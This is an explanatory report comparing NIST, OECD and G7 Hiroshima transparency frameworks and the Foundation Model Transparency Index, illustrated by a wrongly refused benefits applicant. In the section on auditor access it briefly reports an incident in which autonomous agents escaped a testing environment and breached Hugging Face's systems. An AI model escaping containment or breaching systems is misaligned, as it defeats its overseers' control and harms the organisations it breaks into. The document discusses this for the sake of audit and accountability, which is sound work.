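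Under MEASURE 2.9, the organisation explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context, to inform responsible use and governance. The suggested documentation includes the type of model, the training and evaluation data, the proposed uses and the decision thresholds, such as the score at which a tool starts to recommend refusal. Technical staff and auditors can use most of this material, but an official needs an interpretation of the individual score.

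The Playbook action that matters most to applicants is to test explanations before deployment with end users and people the system may affect, asking whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. An applicant can judge whether an explanation is clear but cannot tell whether it accurately describes a neural network. NIST warns that explanations may not accurately summarise complex systems and suggests checking their fidelity, which is how closely they match what the model does. Where possible, it prefers models that are explainable in themselves, such as decision trees and rule-based models. A rule-based program may well be good enough for checking an income limit, and the agency could then avoid much of the problem of inaccurate explanations.

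### Complaints, appeals and incidents

MEASURE 3.3 is the subcategory most relevant to the refused applicant. It calls for processes through which end users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and for the organisation to include the results in its evaluation of the system. The people who evaluate the system should therefore see the reports, the appeals and their results. One Playbook action is to categorise and analyse the type and rate of appeals. If half of all successful appeals concern bank transfers between relatives, the agency has found a fault that the vendor's tests missed. Individual appeals thus also help later applicants, provided that the people who hear them talk to the people who maintain the system.

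Under MANAGE 4.3, the organisation tells relevant AI actors, "including affected communities", about incidents and errors, and documents how it tracks, responds to and recovers from them. NIST suggests keeping a database of errors, near-misses, incidents and negative impacts, with the date, number of reports, severity and response for each. It also suggests keeping a history of versions and changes. With both records, the agency can work out that the errors began with the update of 12 March and find the claims that the new version assessed.

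The agency must then tell "affected communities", which could mean everyone in the district or the 212 people who received a wrong refusal. A notice on the agency's website would arguably reach the community, but many of the 212 would never see it. The Playbook refers to sharing information with "impacted parties", which fits individual letters better. In November 2026, NIST listed incident information sharing as an area for future work, so organisations should not expect a settled practice to copy.

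Most of these nine outcomes concern records that an organisation can keep internal. Only MANAGE 4.3 lists affected people as recipients of information, and it applies after something has gone wrong. None of the nine specifically calls for telling an applicant that an AI system assessed their claim, although an agency could include this in its disclosure policy under GOVERN 1.4.

### Outcomes without a pass mark

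Organizations can choose which individual subcategories and Playbook suggestions to follow. A vendor could adopt the three Govern subcategories and skip MEASURE 3.3 and MANAGE 4.3. It would then have policies and clear responsibilities, but perhaps no way for an applicant to report that the product had misclassified a loan as wages.

NIST sets no fixed thresholds for the subcategories an organisation adopts, and leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgement. For example, the framework sets no maximum error rate for a benefits tool and no minimum period for keeping a log. Two agencies might therefore disagree about whether an explanation that four out of ten applicants understand is good enough.

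MEASURE 1.1 is a partial safeguard because it calls for organisations to document the risks and characteristics they will not or cannot measure. A buyer can ask a vendor for this list, which may be more informative than the list of what the vendor did measure. But the vendor can leave out this subcategory too.

The framework has no inspector either, so nobody from NIST examines the benefits agency's records. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments by independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a colleague from another team can fill the role. By contrast, the OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, has drawn up a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI, which the document calls "super intelligence", in activities such as credit decisions. Its components include documentation and auditability, so an examiner from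 outside the bank can look at the bank's records on a lending tool.

### Should NIST set a minimum?

There are good reasons for a flexible design. NIST has to cater for every kind of organisation, so a single threshold would be as unsuitable as a single list of disclosures under Principle 1.3. NIST and the OECD also both recognise that making a system easier to understand can reduce its accuracy or compromise privacy. Measurement can show the size of the trade-off, but the right choice depends on the values at stake in each case. An agency might accept slightly lower accuracy in a tool whose mistakes applicants can find and correct, while a radiologist choosing a cancer scanner might not.

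Flexibility also makes the framework easier to start using. A small charity can begin with an incident plan without first completing 71 other items. Because methods of documenting AI are still developing, NIST encourages developers to try different transparency tools together with deployers. A mandatory form from January 2023, when NIST released the framework, would by now be a poor fit for many products. Where a sector needs a fixed rule, a legislature or regulator can add one, and some state laws already cite the framework.

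Testers may also describe faults more bluntly when they know that only colleagues will read the report than when they expect it to appear in a newspaper. This is a reason to keep some records internal, but it does not justify keeping an applicant from learning about the fault that affected their claim.

The first objection to the framework's design is also the main objection to Principle 1.3, that the discloser sets its own terms. Here the organisation also chooses the subcategories and the thresholds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 proposal for US regulation, similarly objects that the companies building the most advanced models decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, often with their profits in mind. It proposes a common scale of hazards, set by NIST and other bodies, and independent examiners inside the companies, similar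 to the Pentagon staff who oversee weapons production in contractors' factories.

That proposal concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Permanent examiners would be excessive for most benefits software, but the complaint about self-assessment still applies. A refused applicant usually cannot choose another agency, so the agency has less commercial reason to explain itself than a shop that might lose a customer.

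The lack of thresholds also makes it hard to compare products. One vendor may report the share of documents its product reads correctly, and another the share of recommendations that officials accept. Both figures could be 96 percent, but the agency could not learn from either how many eligible people the product would refuse. A common reporting format would help, even without a common pass mark. In July 2026 NIST published a first draft of guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation and accepted comments until 16 September. NIST hopes that drafts of this kind will become the basis for formal standards.

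On balance, the flexible design works well for technical and internal records, where honesty benefits the organisation itself, but it is much weaker on notice and appeals. An agency saves itself trouble later by finding a fault in its logs, but creates more work for itself straight away by helping applicants appeal. Setting a minimum requirement for notice and appeals would remove little useful flexibility, since almost any agency can tell an applicant that it used AI and where to send a complaint.

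### Comparison with the OECD principle

The table compares the framework with the 2024 text of Principle 1.3.

| | OECD Principle 1.3 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive information? | People in general, stakeholders who interact with AI, people affected by an output, and people adversely affected by one | AI actors and people who interact with or use the system. Affected communities should hear about incidents and errors |
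| When? | No fixed time. The purposes imply notice at the interaction and an explanation after the output | Throughout the lifecycle, with the level of information depending on the stage |
| For what purpose? | To understand AI in general, to know when they are dealing with it, and to understand or challenge an output | To manage risks, to support accountability and to make redress possible |
| Can an affected person contest an output? | People adversely affected should receive information that enables a challenge, but the principle sets up no procedure | MEASURE 3.3 calls for an appeals process, but organisations may leave it out, and it does not specify what the person appealing should receive |

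The last row shows why an agency might want to use both texts. An agency that followed only Principle 1.3 could give the applicant a clear account of the disputed $700 but no way to reply. MEASURE 3.3 provides for appeals, but if the agency adopted only that provision, the applicant might not know what to dispute.

NIST also addresses appeals in MANAGE 4.1, which includes "appeal and override" in the plan for monitoring a system after deployment, and in the Playbook's suggestions for GOVERN 1.5, which include ways for affected people to contest problematic outcomes. The Playbook also suggests opt-out mechanisms there, which have no counterpart in Principle 1.3. For a benefits applicant, opting out could mean asking an official to assess the claim without the AI system.

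The work that the two texts require also overlaps. To write the good refusal letter, the agency needs to know which document the figure came from, what the system recommended and where it tends to go wrong. An agency that has kept logs under MEASURE 2.8 and documented the system's limits under MAP 2.2 already has most of this information. The letter then takes little extra work, which weakens any argument that an explanation is not feasible.

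### The revision of the framework

NIST is revising version 1.0, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework among its future products, and no draft had appeared by early December 2026. A revised Playbook will follow once the framework is finished, so version 1.0 and its Playbook remain the ones to use.

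Neither Section 3.4 nor the nine subcategories on transparency mention any of the three subjects, so NIST does not need to change these passages to follow the instruction. NIST could still rewrite any of them for other reasons.

The most obvious target is GOVERN 3, whose heading prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Deleting the whole category would also remove GOVERN 3.2, which covers the roles and responsibilities of the people who oversee AI systems. One of its Playbook actions is to establish policies that improve the explanation, interpretation and overall transparency of these systems. NIST could keep GOVERN 3.2 by moving it to another category.

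The Playbook's advice on MEASURE 2.9 may also be at risk. NIST suggests reporting error rates across demographic groups and other relevant segments, and an editor might treat the reference to demographic groups as a matter of equity. Reporting these rates is also ordinary quality control, because if the benefits product misreads twice as many documents from applicants over 70, the official needs to know that before accepting its next recommendation.

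The September 2026 order on "superintelligence" leaves statutory definitions alone, so it is likely to change only the framework's vocabulary.

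## The OECD's 2026 guidance for companies

In February 2026 the OECD published the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It is more practical than Principle 1.3, which does not specify which documents a vendor should write or who should receive them. The guidance is meant to help companies apply both the AI Principles and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a broader set of standards on responsible business conduct. Due diligence here means finding harm a company may cause or be connected with, acting on it and accounting for the result.

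The OECD says the guidance draws on the work of an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance.

The guidance is voluntary but, unlike the AI Principles, it has a complaints process. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises run offices called National Contact Points, where anyone can bring a case against a company. The OECD suggests that these offices use the new guidance when they consider alleged violations. The offices offer mediation and must publish a final statement, which may include recommendations. A person denied benefits could therefore complain about a multinational vendor of benefits software, but the vendor could decline mediation.

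### Three groups of companies

The OECD sorts companies by what they do:

- **Group 1** supplies inputs such as data, code, money, computing power and hardware.
- **Group 2** designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems. This includes firms that adapt an existing model for a particular business use.
- **Group 3** uses AI systems in its own operations, products and services.

In the benefits case, the model developer and the vendor belong to Group 2. The cloud host belongs to Group 1, but would also belong to Group 2 if it operated the system for customers. The agency is a public body, not a company, but its position is like that of a private insurer in Group 3 that uses similar software to assess claims.

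The word "deploy" can cause confusion. The OECD uses it to mean making a system available, as the vendor does, whereas a "deployer" under the EU AI Act is an organisation that uses a system, as the agency does.

Most of the practical examples are for Group 2, but the other groups also have due diligence to do. For a company in Group 3, AI is one risk among many. A furniture maker that uses a chatbot to answer questions about delivery times may reasonably spend more effort on safety in its sawmills than on the chatbot.

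### Six steps and their NIST counterparts

Companies carry out the six steps continuously and often at the same time. For each step, the table gives an example from the benefits case and the parts of the NIST framework that the OECD lists as related.

| OECD step | What the benefits vendor might do | Related parts of the NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management | Make a senior manager responsible for AI risks | Govern |
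| 2. Identify and assess harm | Test how often the product misreads documents, and who loses benefits as a result | Govern 1 and 4, Map 1 to 5 |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate harm | Stop the product from reading handwritten letters until it can do so reliably | Map 1, Manage 1 to 4 |
| 4. Track results | Check whether wrong refusals have become rarer | Measure 1 and 4 |
| 5. Communicate | Publish the fault and the action taken | Manage 4 |
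| 6. Provide or co-operate in remediation | Help the agency find and reopen wrong refusals | None |

The OECD provides similar references to about 20 frameworks, according to *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. These references can save a company from doing the same work twice. For example, a vendor that has recorded its product's intended uses under MAP 1.1 can use that record in Step 2.

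However, the OECD warns that its tables are "not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the expectations may differ. For example, its glossary defines risk differently from NIST. NIST combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which may be good or bad. In the OECD guidance, risk is the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, including harm a company is linked to only through its suppliers or customers. The OECD also notes that NIST's framework includes transferring or accepting a risk as possible responses. A vendor that accepted a 2 percent rate of wrong refusals could be following the NIST framework, but the OECD would still expect it to try to reduce the rate over time.

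The table also omits Measure 2 and Measure 3, which contain the subcategories on transparency risks (2.8), explaining the model (2.9) and appeals (3.3). One of the OECD's examples under Step 3 is to set up ways for users to report problems and appeal outcomes, which almost exactly matches Measure 3.3. A vendor that used only the table to find NIST's advice on transparency would miss some of the most relevant parts.

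The empty cell for Step 6 reflects a more substantial difference. The OECD believes other frameworks deal less fully with remediation and with involving the people affected. Step 6 is meant to put people back in the position they would have been in without the harm. An appeal under the NIST framework might end with a corrected decision, but an applicant who fell behind on rent because of a wrong refusal may also need back payments and compensation.

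### What Box 2.8 covers

The main passage on transparency is Box 2.8, in Step 3. The OECD defines three terms there.

Transparency covers telling people that AI is involved and helping them understand the system, as it does in the commentary on Principle 1.3. One aim is to let users and consumers make better-informed choices. People applying for a public benefit have little choice of system, so being told that AI is involved helps them mainly as a starting point for questions.

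**Explainability** means enabling stakeholders to understand how a system reaches an outcome. Under the guidance, companies should provide easy-to-understand information that lets people challenge a harmful outcome, including the factors and logic behind the outcome "to the extent practicable". This wording is closer to the 2019 text of Principle 1.3 than to the 2024 text because it again links people's ability to challenge an outcome to an explanation. A vendor with an opaque product could try to revive the argument that the 2024 revision removed. The 2024 text is the better guide on this point because the guidance is meant to help companies implement the Principles and does not amend them.

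A separate, firmer recommendation in Step 3 is that companies should have mechanisms for explaining automated decisions, especially those that may significantly affect individuals. The explanations should cover the logic, the main parameters and the potential outcomes at a level the average user can understand.

**Traceability** again means keeping records, here including the system's code. The OECD suggests that companies document the following, where relevant and feasible:

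- the system's uses and risks
- data sources, and how the company collected and processed the data
- the complete code, including the software libraries it needs
- instructions for running the code so that it reproduces the same outputs
- how people use the outputs, and whether AI generated them
- the plan for monitoring the system, including performance measures and thresholds
- known deficiencies, limitations and biases, and whether and how the company has told the relevant stakeholders about them.

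The last item is especially useful because it shows whether the vendor told the agency about any faults it knows of, such as the product mistaking loans for wages. A vendor that has to write "not communicated" next to a serious fault will probably reconsider withholding it.

The list mostly covers how a company develops and monitors a system. It does not expressly include a log of individual cases, although the OECD says traceability often captures details such as input data. The refused applicant needs such a log more than anything on the list, so an agency should not treat the list as complete.

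### Forms of disclosure for different readers

The OECD advises companies to tailor disclosures to their audiences, which may require several documents at different levels of detail. It names five forms of disclosure but does not match them to audiences. The table shows a sensible way to match them for the benefits product.

| Form | Typical content | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI nutrition label | A very short summary in a standard layout | Applicants and the public |
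| Data sheet | The origin, contents and gaps of a dataset | The vendor's testers, auditors |
| Model card | The intended uses, test results and limits of a model | The vendor that builds on the model |
| System card | The same information for the whole product | The agency and the staff who train its officials |
| Technical report | How the developer built and tested the system | Auditors and researchers |

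None of these documents contains information about an individual applicant's case. A model card might report that a model misreads 4 percent of bank statements, but an applicant needs to know whether it misread theirs, and that information still has to be in the refusal letter.

The OECD also suggests that companies write a single guide for outsiders covering intended uses, limitations, design choices and deployment advice, and update it as they learn more. This would help an agency that otherwise has to search release notes to learn whether a known fault still exists.

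### What "context" includes

Box 2.8 gives a clearer idea of what "appropriate to the context" means than Principle 1.3 itself. The OECD mentions five considerations that can affect how much a company explains and how:

- the significance of the outcome
- the audience
- technical feasibility, including any loss of accuracy
- cost, especially for small firms
- privacy and security.

Most of these considerations also appear in the commentary on Principle 1.3. Only the significance of the outcome is consistently a reason to explain more. The audience affects the form of an explanation more than the amount. For example, the agency's technical staff can use a table of error rates by document type, while an applicant needs a sentence about one document. Feasibility, cost and privacy usually limit an explanation. Comparing two applicants, for instance, could reveal one person's income to the other.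 A vendor could easily cite these limits and overlook how much the outcome matters, so an agency should ask it to address all five considerations.

The OECD argues that developers cannot learn properly from a failure if they don't understand what led to it. This argument for explainability should appeal to vendors. The trade-off between explainability and accuracy is also less fixed than it sounds. In the OECD's example, a healthcare company consults doctors and patients and learns that they value interpretability more than a marginal gain in accuracy. The people who rely on a system may therefore weigh the trade-off quite differently from its developer.

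Box 2.6 lists separate factors that determine how much a company should do about risk in general. They are the context of its operations (such as its role in the value chain, its influence over others and its technical capabilities), its size, its involvement in the harm, and the severity of the harm. On involvement, the OECD distinguishes between causing harm, contributing to it substantially, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how reversible it is. One of the OECD's examples of wide reach is a welfare service in which biased AI recommendations cancel financial aid for thousands of families.

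The two sets overlap, since severity resembles the significance of the outcome, and size is related to cost. But they are used to decide different things. Suppose a data supplier sold the vendor a set of sample bank statements that contained no loans between relatives. The supplier's limited involvement may reduce what it has to do about the resulting wrong refusals, but not the explanation an applicant should receive, because the refusal is just as serious for the applicant whoever made the mistake. Box 2.6 helps companies divide the work, and in it the OECD says that no company should shift its responsibility to others.

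The OECD still expects small firms to carry out due diligence. It encourages them to pool resources through industry initiatives, and larger companies to help their smaller partners. For instance, a six-person vendor might adapt a model developer's test documents instead of writing its own.

### Should companies disclose source code and datasets?

According to Box 2.8, transparency does not have to include source code, other proprietary code or datasets, "depending on the context and unless required by law". The OECD adds that these might be too technically complex to help anyone understand an outcome.

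The argument from usefulness is convincing for most applicants. A person who wants to know why the agency counted a loan as wages will not find out from 200,000 lines of code. The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an EU data protection case, supports this view. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that merely sending someone an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, and that it could be more appropriate to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

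The other main argument is trade secrets, since a vendor that publishes its code may lose the product to a competitor with lower costs. ITI, a technology industry association, wants lawmakers to ensure that transparency requirements do not affect sensitive intellectual property or source code. Secrecy can also keep applicants from gaming the scores. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) argues for hiding the model and the scoring rubric from grant applicants for this reason. This argument is stronger for grant proposals, which applicants can write to please a model, than for benefits, where the eligibility rules should be public anyway. Publishing datasets may also raise privacy problems, since a benefits vendor's training data could include other people's medical letters.

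But auditors and researchers have different needs than applicants do. The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), one of the sources for Box 2.8, concludes that independent evaluators will sometimes need documentation, data, code and models, subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) reports that some commenters also wanted creators and individuals to be able to request access to datasets to find their own copyrighted works or personal data. A summary of the dataset would not let them do this.

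The Austrian case shows why someone outside the company may need to check an explanation, since even a clear one can be false and the person who receives it usually cannot tell. According to the referring court, Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information that showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company would have to explain any such difference.

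How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is testing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing capacity. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the model's internal workings when estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive when detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

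For the benefits product, this suggests that an auditor could learn a lot about bias by submitting many test applications, without seeing inside the model. An auditor who suspects that the vendor is manipulating the answers would need to look inside. The evidence is limited because the simulations of these two audits used small models that the researchers trained for the purpose, and internal access in the study meant access to the model's intermediate calculations, not to source code or training data. Still, it is a good reason not to set one rule for all audits.

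Companies can also disclose information confidentially, as the OECD recommends in Step 3 for due diligence information that is not public. They can share it under a non-disclosure agreement or with a trusted industry or multi-stakeholder body. The NTIA similarly suggests vetting researchers and limiting and monitoring their access. Technical methods may also help. The proposal on grant evaluation would let auditors verify that an agency used the model and rubric it had declared, while keeping both hidden from applicants.

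A confidential check may still not be thorough. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An agency should therefore agree on the questions, the access and the right to publish before it signs an audit contract.

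Under the Court's ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Member states cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is better than leaving the decision to the vendor, who has an interest in keeping the information secret.

The OECD's statement is therefore a reasonable default for what companies publish or send to applicants. It is a poor reason to refuse an auditor access to the code, because its argument about complexity concerns people who want to understand an outcome, and auditors are trained to read code. The OECD's advice to record the complete code would also make little sense if nobody outside the development team could examine it.

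### Telling the public

Step 5 is about public communication. The OECD asks companies to publish relevant information on their due diligence, such as:

- their policies and how they track and respond to serious incidents
- significant harms and risks, and how they decided which to address first
- what they have done or plan to do, with timelines and details of tests where possible
- what the system can and cannot do, and where people should and should not use it
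- any part they have played in remediation.

Companies should also publish meaningful information about every significant new release that may be widely used. The information should be regular, timely, accurate, detailed enough to use, and presented differently for different readers. For example, a vendor could publish error rates in an annual report and send agencies a one-page warning as soon as it finds a serious fault. Some large developers already report similar information under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct.

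These disclosures are subject to commercial confidentiality, competition law and security. A footnote adds that companies need not disclose information that may endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it to make fully informed decisions and to avoid being misled. The footnote makes no such exception for people harmed by the system, but in the main text the OECD asks companies that cause or contribute to human rights impacts or other notable risks to give the people affected all the information relevant to them, especially when they raise concerns. A vendor facing complaints about wrongly refused benefits should follow the main text, since telling an applicant which document its product misread is unlikely to endanger its competitive position.

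### Telling business partners

A company that buys or supplies AI often needs more than the public does. For higher-risk systems, the OECD suggests that companies in Groups 1 and 3 ask those in Group 2 for six kinds of information. The benefits agency could put them to its vendor as questions:

1. Which national or international standards on responsible AI have you committed to?
2. Which significant harms or risks have you found?
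3. How do you decide which risks to address first?
4. What have you done about them, what do you plan to do, and by when?
5. How do you check whether it worked?
6. How will you help to put things right if the product harms someone?

The second question is probably the most revealing. An answer such as "In our tests the product counted one loan in eight as wages" would show officials what to check and give them a figure to compare with the agency's own complaints, whereas they would learn nothing from "We take all risks seriously."

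The vendor should also explain enough for its customers to interpret the output and use it properly. The NTIA recommends that developers tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers tell developers about changes they have made to the system and its actual effects. The agency should therefore tell the vendor about any pattern it finds in successful appeals.

If a vendor does not answer, the OECD advises the customer to consult other sources, such as academic studies, safety ratings and reports by non-governmental organisations, and to keep asking. The customer can write its expectations into the contract or make future orders depend on better information. Ending the relationship is a last resort and may be impossible, because only a handful of companies develop general-purpose models. A customer that has to stay should keep monitoring the supplier and review the decision when circumstances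 change.

### What the guidance leaves out

OECD Watch, which campaigned with civil society and union partners for a stronger text, was disappointed with the result. It argues that the guidance fails to identify AI's many human and environmental risks and lacks detailed examples of harm to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also criticises the OECD for not addressing governments as users and potential misusers of AI, and for implying rather than stating that other standards are weak on stakeholder engagement and remedy.

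The OECD chose what it calls a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the guidance would not go out of date. As Freshfields explains, this means companies have to identify and prioritise risks according to their own circumstances. The guidance mentions some specific problems, including the mental health of workers who label graphic images and the water consumption of data centres. It also lists uses that other frameworks consider potentially high-risk, such as deciding who gets access to essential public services. These examples are scattered, so a company would have to assemble its own list.

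This weakens disclosure, because a company can publish only the risks it has looked for. A vendor that never considered how its product treats people with irregular incomes could follow Step 5 carefully and still say nothing about them. A list of common risks for each type of use would make such omissions easier to spot, and the OECD could update it without rewriting the six steps. The OECD has announced an online tool with use cases, planned for later in 2026, that could serve this purpose. OECD Watch wants the tool to focus on the leading risks and types of company.

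The criticism about governments is particularly relevant to the benefits case. The guidance has a good deal of advice for the vendor, the model developer and the cloud host, but the agency that makes the decision has to use the advice written for Group 3.

Despite these objections, OECD Watch considers the guidance useful. It values the practical actions for each step, the coverage of suppliers and users as well as developers, and the emphasis on involving affected people throughout. It recommends that civil society groups cite the guidance in complaints and policy work on harm from AI.

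## What AI companies disclose about their models

The OECD guidance lets companies decide most of what they publish. Two sources show how much they choose to disclose. The OECD collects companies' own descriptions of how they manage AI risks, and a team of researchers, mainly from Stanford and Princeton, scores model developers on how much they reveal. Most of this evidence concerns the companies at the start of the benefits agency's supply chain, whose documents the vendor and the agency have to rely on.

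### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan. That December it adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including public reporting. It then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies apply the code, and the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025.

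The first version of the OECD's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework had 39 questions, mostly open-ended, on subjects such as risk assessment, security and how users can recognise AI-generated content. Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, replaces many of these with tick-boxes. Respondents now state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy them, and the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* marks the questions recommended for each role. For example, the question about sources of training data is for model developers, while the one about documenting a system's limitations is for all three roles, so a benefits agency that deploys a system could answer it too.

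By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations in 11 countries, assuming two unnamed entries belong to the same US company. Of these, 35 are from 2026, submitted by organisations in nine countries. Respondents include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to complete the new version, but several of them, including Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank, had no 2026 report on the list.

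Under the rules in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether its answers are true. The organisation must attest that they are true to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD may delist one that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. Somebody outside the OECD would usually have to find any false answers, so a report is better evidence of what a company is willing to claim publicly than of what it does.

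### What companies wrote in the first round

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses the first 20 reports. A summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, says that companies selling to consumers publish model cards or system cards, while those selling to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A benefits agency may therefore be able to get information that the public cannot, but only if it asks before signing. Most respondents tell users through policies or product design that AI is involved. They often share information with academics and governments, and less often with civil society groups, which are more likely to represent people like the refused applicant.

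Several participants found that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams, a benefit that does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report.

Outside readers got less from the exercise. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on a single model. Some organisations gave links instead of answers. Most did not clearly distinguish current practices from plans, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. A vendor comparing two developers could learn that both test their models for weaknesses, but not which model makes more errors when reading bank statements.

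Bogen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something, not how it did it. They also suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail because they can refer readers to documents they have already prepared, even though they have the resources to give more.

Version 2.0 should make the reports easier to compare, since a reader can quickly see which companies ticked which boxes. However, a tick beside "limitations" shows only that a company has published some limitations somewhere. The main question on this subject also combines whether the company publishes documents on capabilities and limitations with whether non-technical readers can understand them. The only possible answers are yes, no and not applicable, so a company whose documents are thorough but too technical for those readers has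 no accurate answer. A separate box for plain-language summaries partly makes up for this.

### How two developers answered the same questions

OpenAI and Anthropic each filed a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025, and both filed new reports in October 2026. The table compares their 2025 answers on limitations and some related subjects.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
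|---|---|---|
| Where to find capabilities and limitations | System cards, a document on how its models should behave, and usage policies | Its Transparency Hub, which links to the system card for the model current at the time |
| When it publishes a card | Typically when a release advances the frontier or brings new risks | With each model release, either as a card or as an addendum |
| How people learn that they are dealing with AI | Businesses that build on its models must disclose it unless it is obvious | Notices at sign-up and in the terms of service, and reminders in conversations that Claude can make mistakes |
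| Sources of training data | General information in system cards, limited by trade secrets | A reference to the model report on its Transparency Hub |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a limitation of any model when answering the question about limitations. OpenAI describes its documents over several paragraphs. Anthropic lists three short items and states in one of them that its public documentation includes everything on the OECD's list. Anthropic's commitment is firmer, though its answer is shorter, because "with each model release" leaves less room for exceptions than OpenAI's "typically".

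Readers have to follow the links to find the limitations themselves. Bogen and colleagues point out that linked pages can change or disappear, which makes it hard to track what a company disclosed from one year to the next. An auditor investigating a refusal from June 2025, for example, needs the page as it was then.

The reminder that Claude can make mistakes appears at a useful moment, but it applies equally to every other model and would not help a benefits official decide which documents to check. Anthropic could hardly make a notice to all users much more specific, but the vendor knows that its product reads bank statements and should replace the general warning with a specific one.

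Anthropic describes its Transparency Hub in *Building trust in AI*, a post on the OECD's website. The hub brings together information on how the company develops and tests its models and how it enforces its rules on users. Anthropic says standard model cards are technically comprehensive but often fail to tell non-specialists what they need to know, so it added a simpler "model report" with the main facts and test results. The post includes no evidence that non-specialists understand the new format better. Still, offering both a short report and a longer model card is close to what the OECD recommends for audiences with different needs.

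### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies can build products on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers of these models one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what counts as sufficient disclosure, and an example. The indicator on basic model information, for instance, requires a developer to disclose the model's size, components and architecture, and the types of input and output it handles.

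*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) revises a set of indicators originally drawn from earlier work on AI transparency. The revisions reflect new research, changes in the industry and lessons from the index's two earlier editions. An advisory board and outside AI researchers reviewed the new set. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

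The team assesses each developer's most prominent model and lets the developer respond to the scores. In 2023 it used only information that was already public. Since 2024 it has asked developers to write reports, which can include previously unpublished information. For the 2025 edition it contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Six of those 13 did not supply a report, so the team gathered the information itself, using an AI agent to help search and checking everything the agent found.

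| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 14 |

IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score in any edition, while the image-generator company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last place. Amazon scored 12 in 2023, but Fortune (2023) noted that Amazon had not yet made the model generally available, so few people outside the company needed to know its limits.

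### Why the yearly averages are hard to compare

The averages are better evidence that transparency improved greatly in 2024 than that it collapsed afterward, because the 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators. In their 2024 reports, developers released new information on an average of 16.6 of these indicators, some of it about subjects on which they had been especially secretive, such as the computing power used for training. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking companies for information they already had and were willing to publish.

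In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that they added new topics and raised the standard for several existing ones to make sure disclosures were useful. A company could therefore lose points even if it published the same information as the year before.

The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025, and all four scored below the average. Without them, the average would have been about 49 instead of 41.

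Companies also put less effort into reporting. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Wan and colleagues find that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports and engage with the researchers. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points in a year when the researchers had to prepare its initial report. The company may have disclosed less, or the researchers may simply have missed information that Anthropic could have pointed them to.

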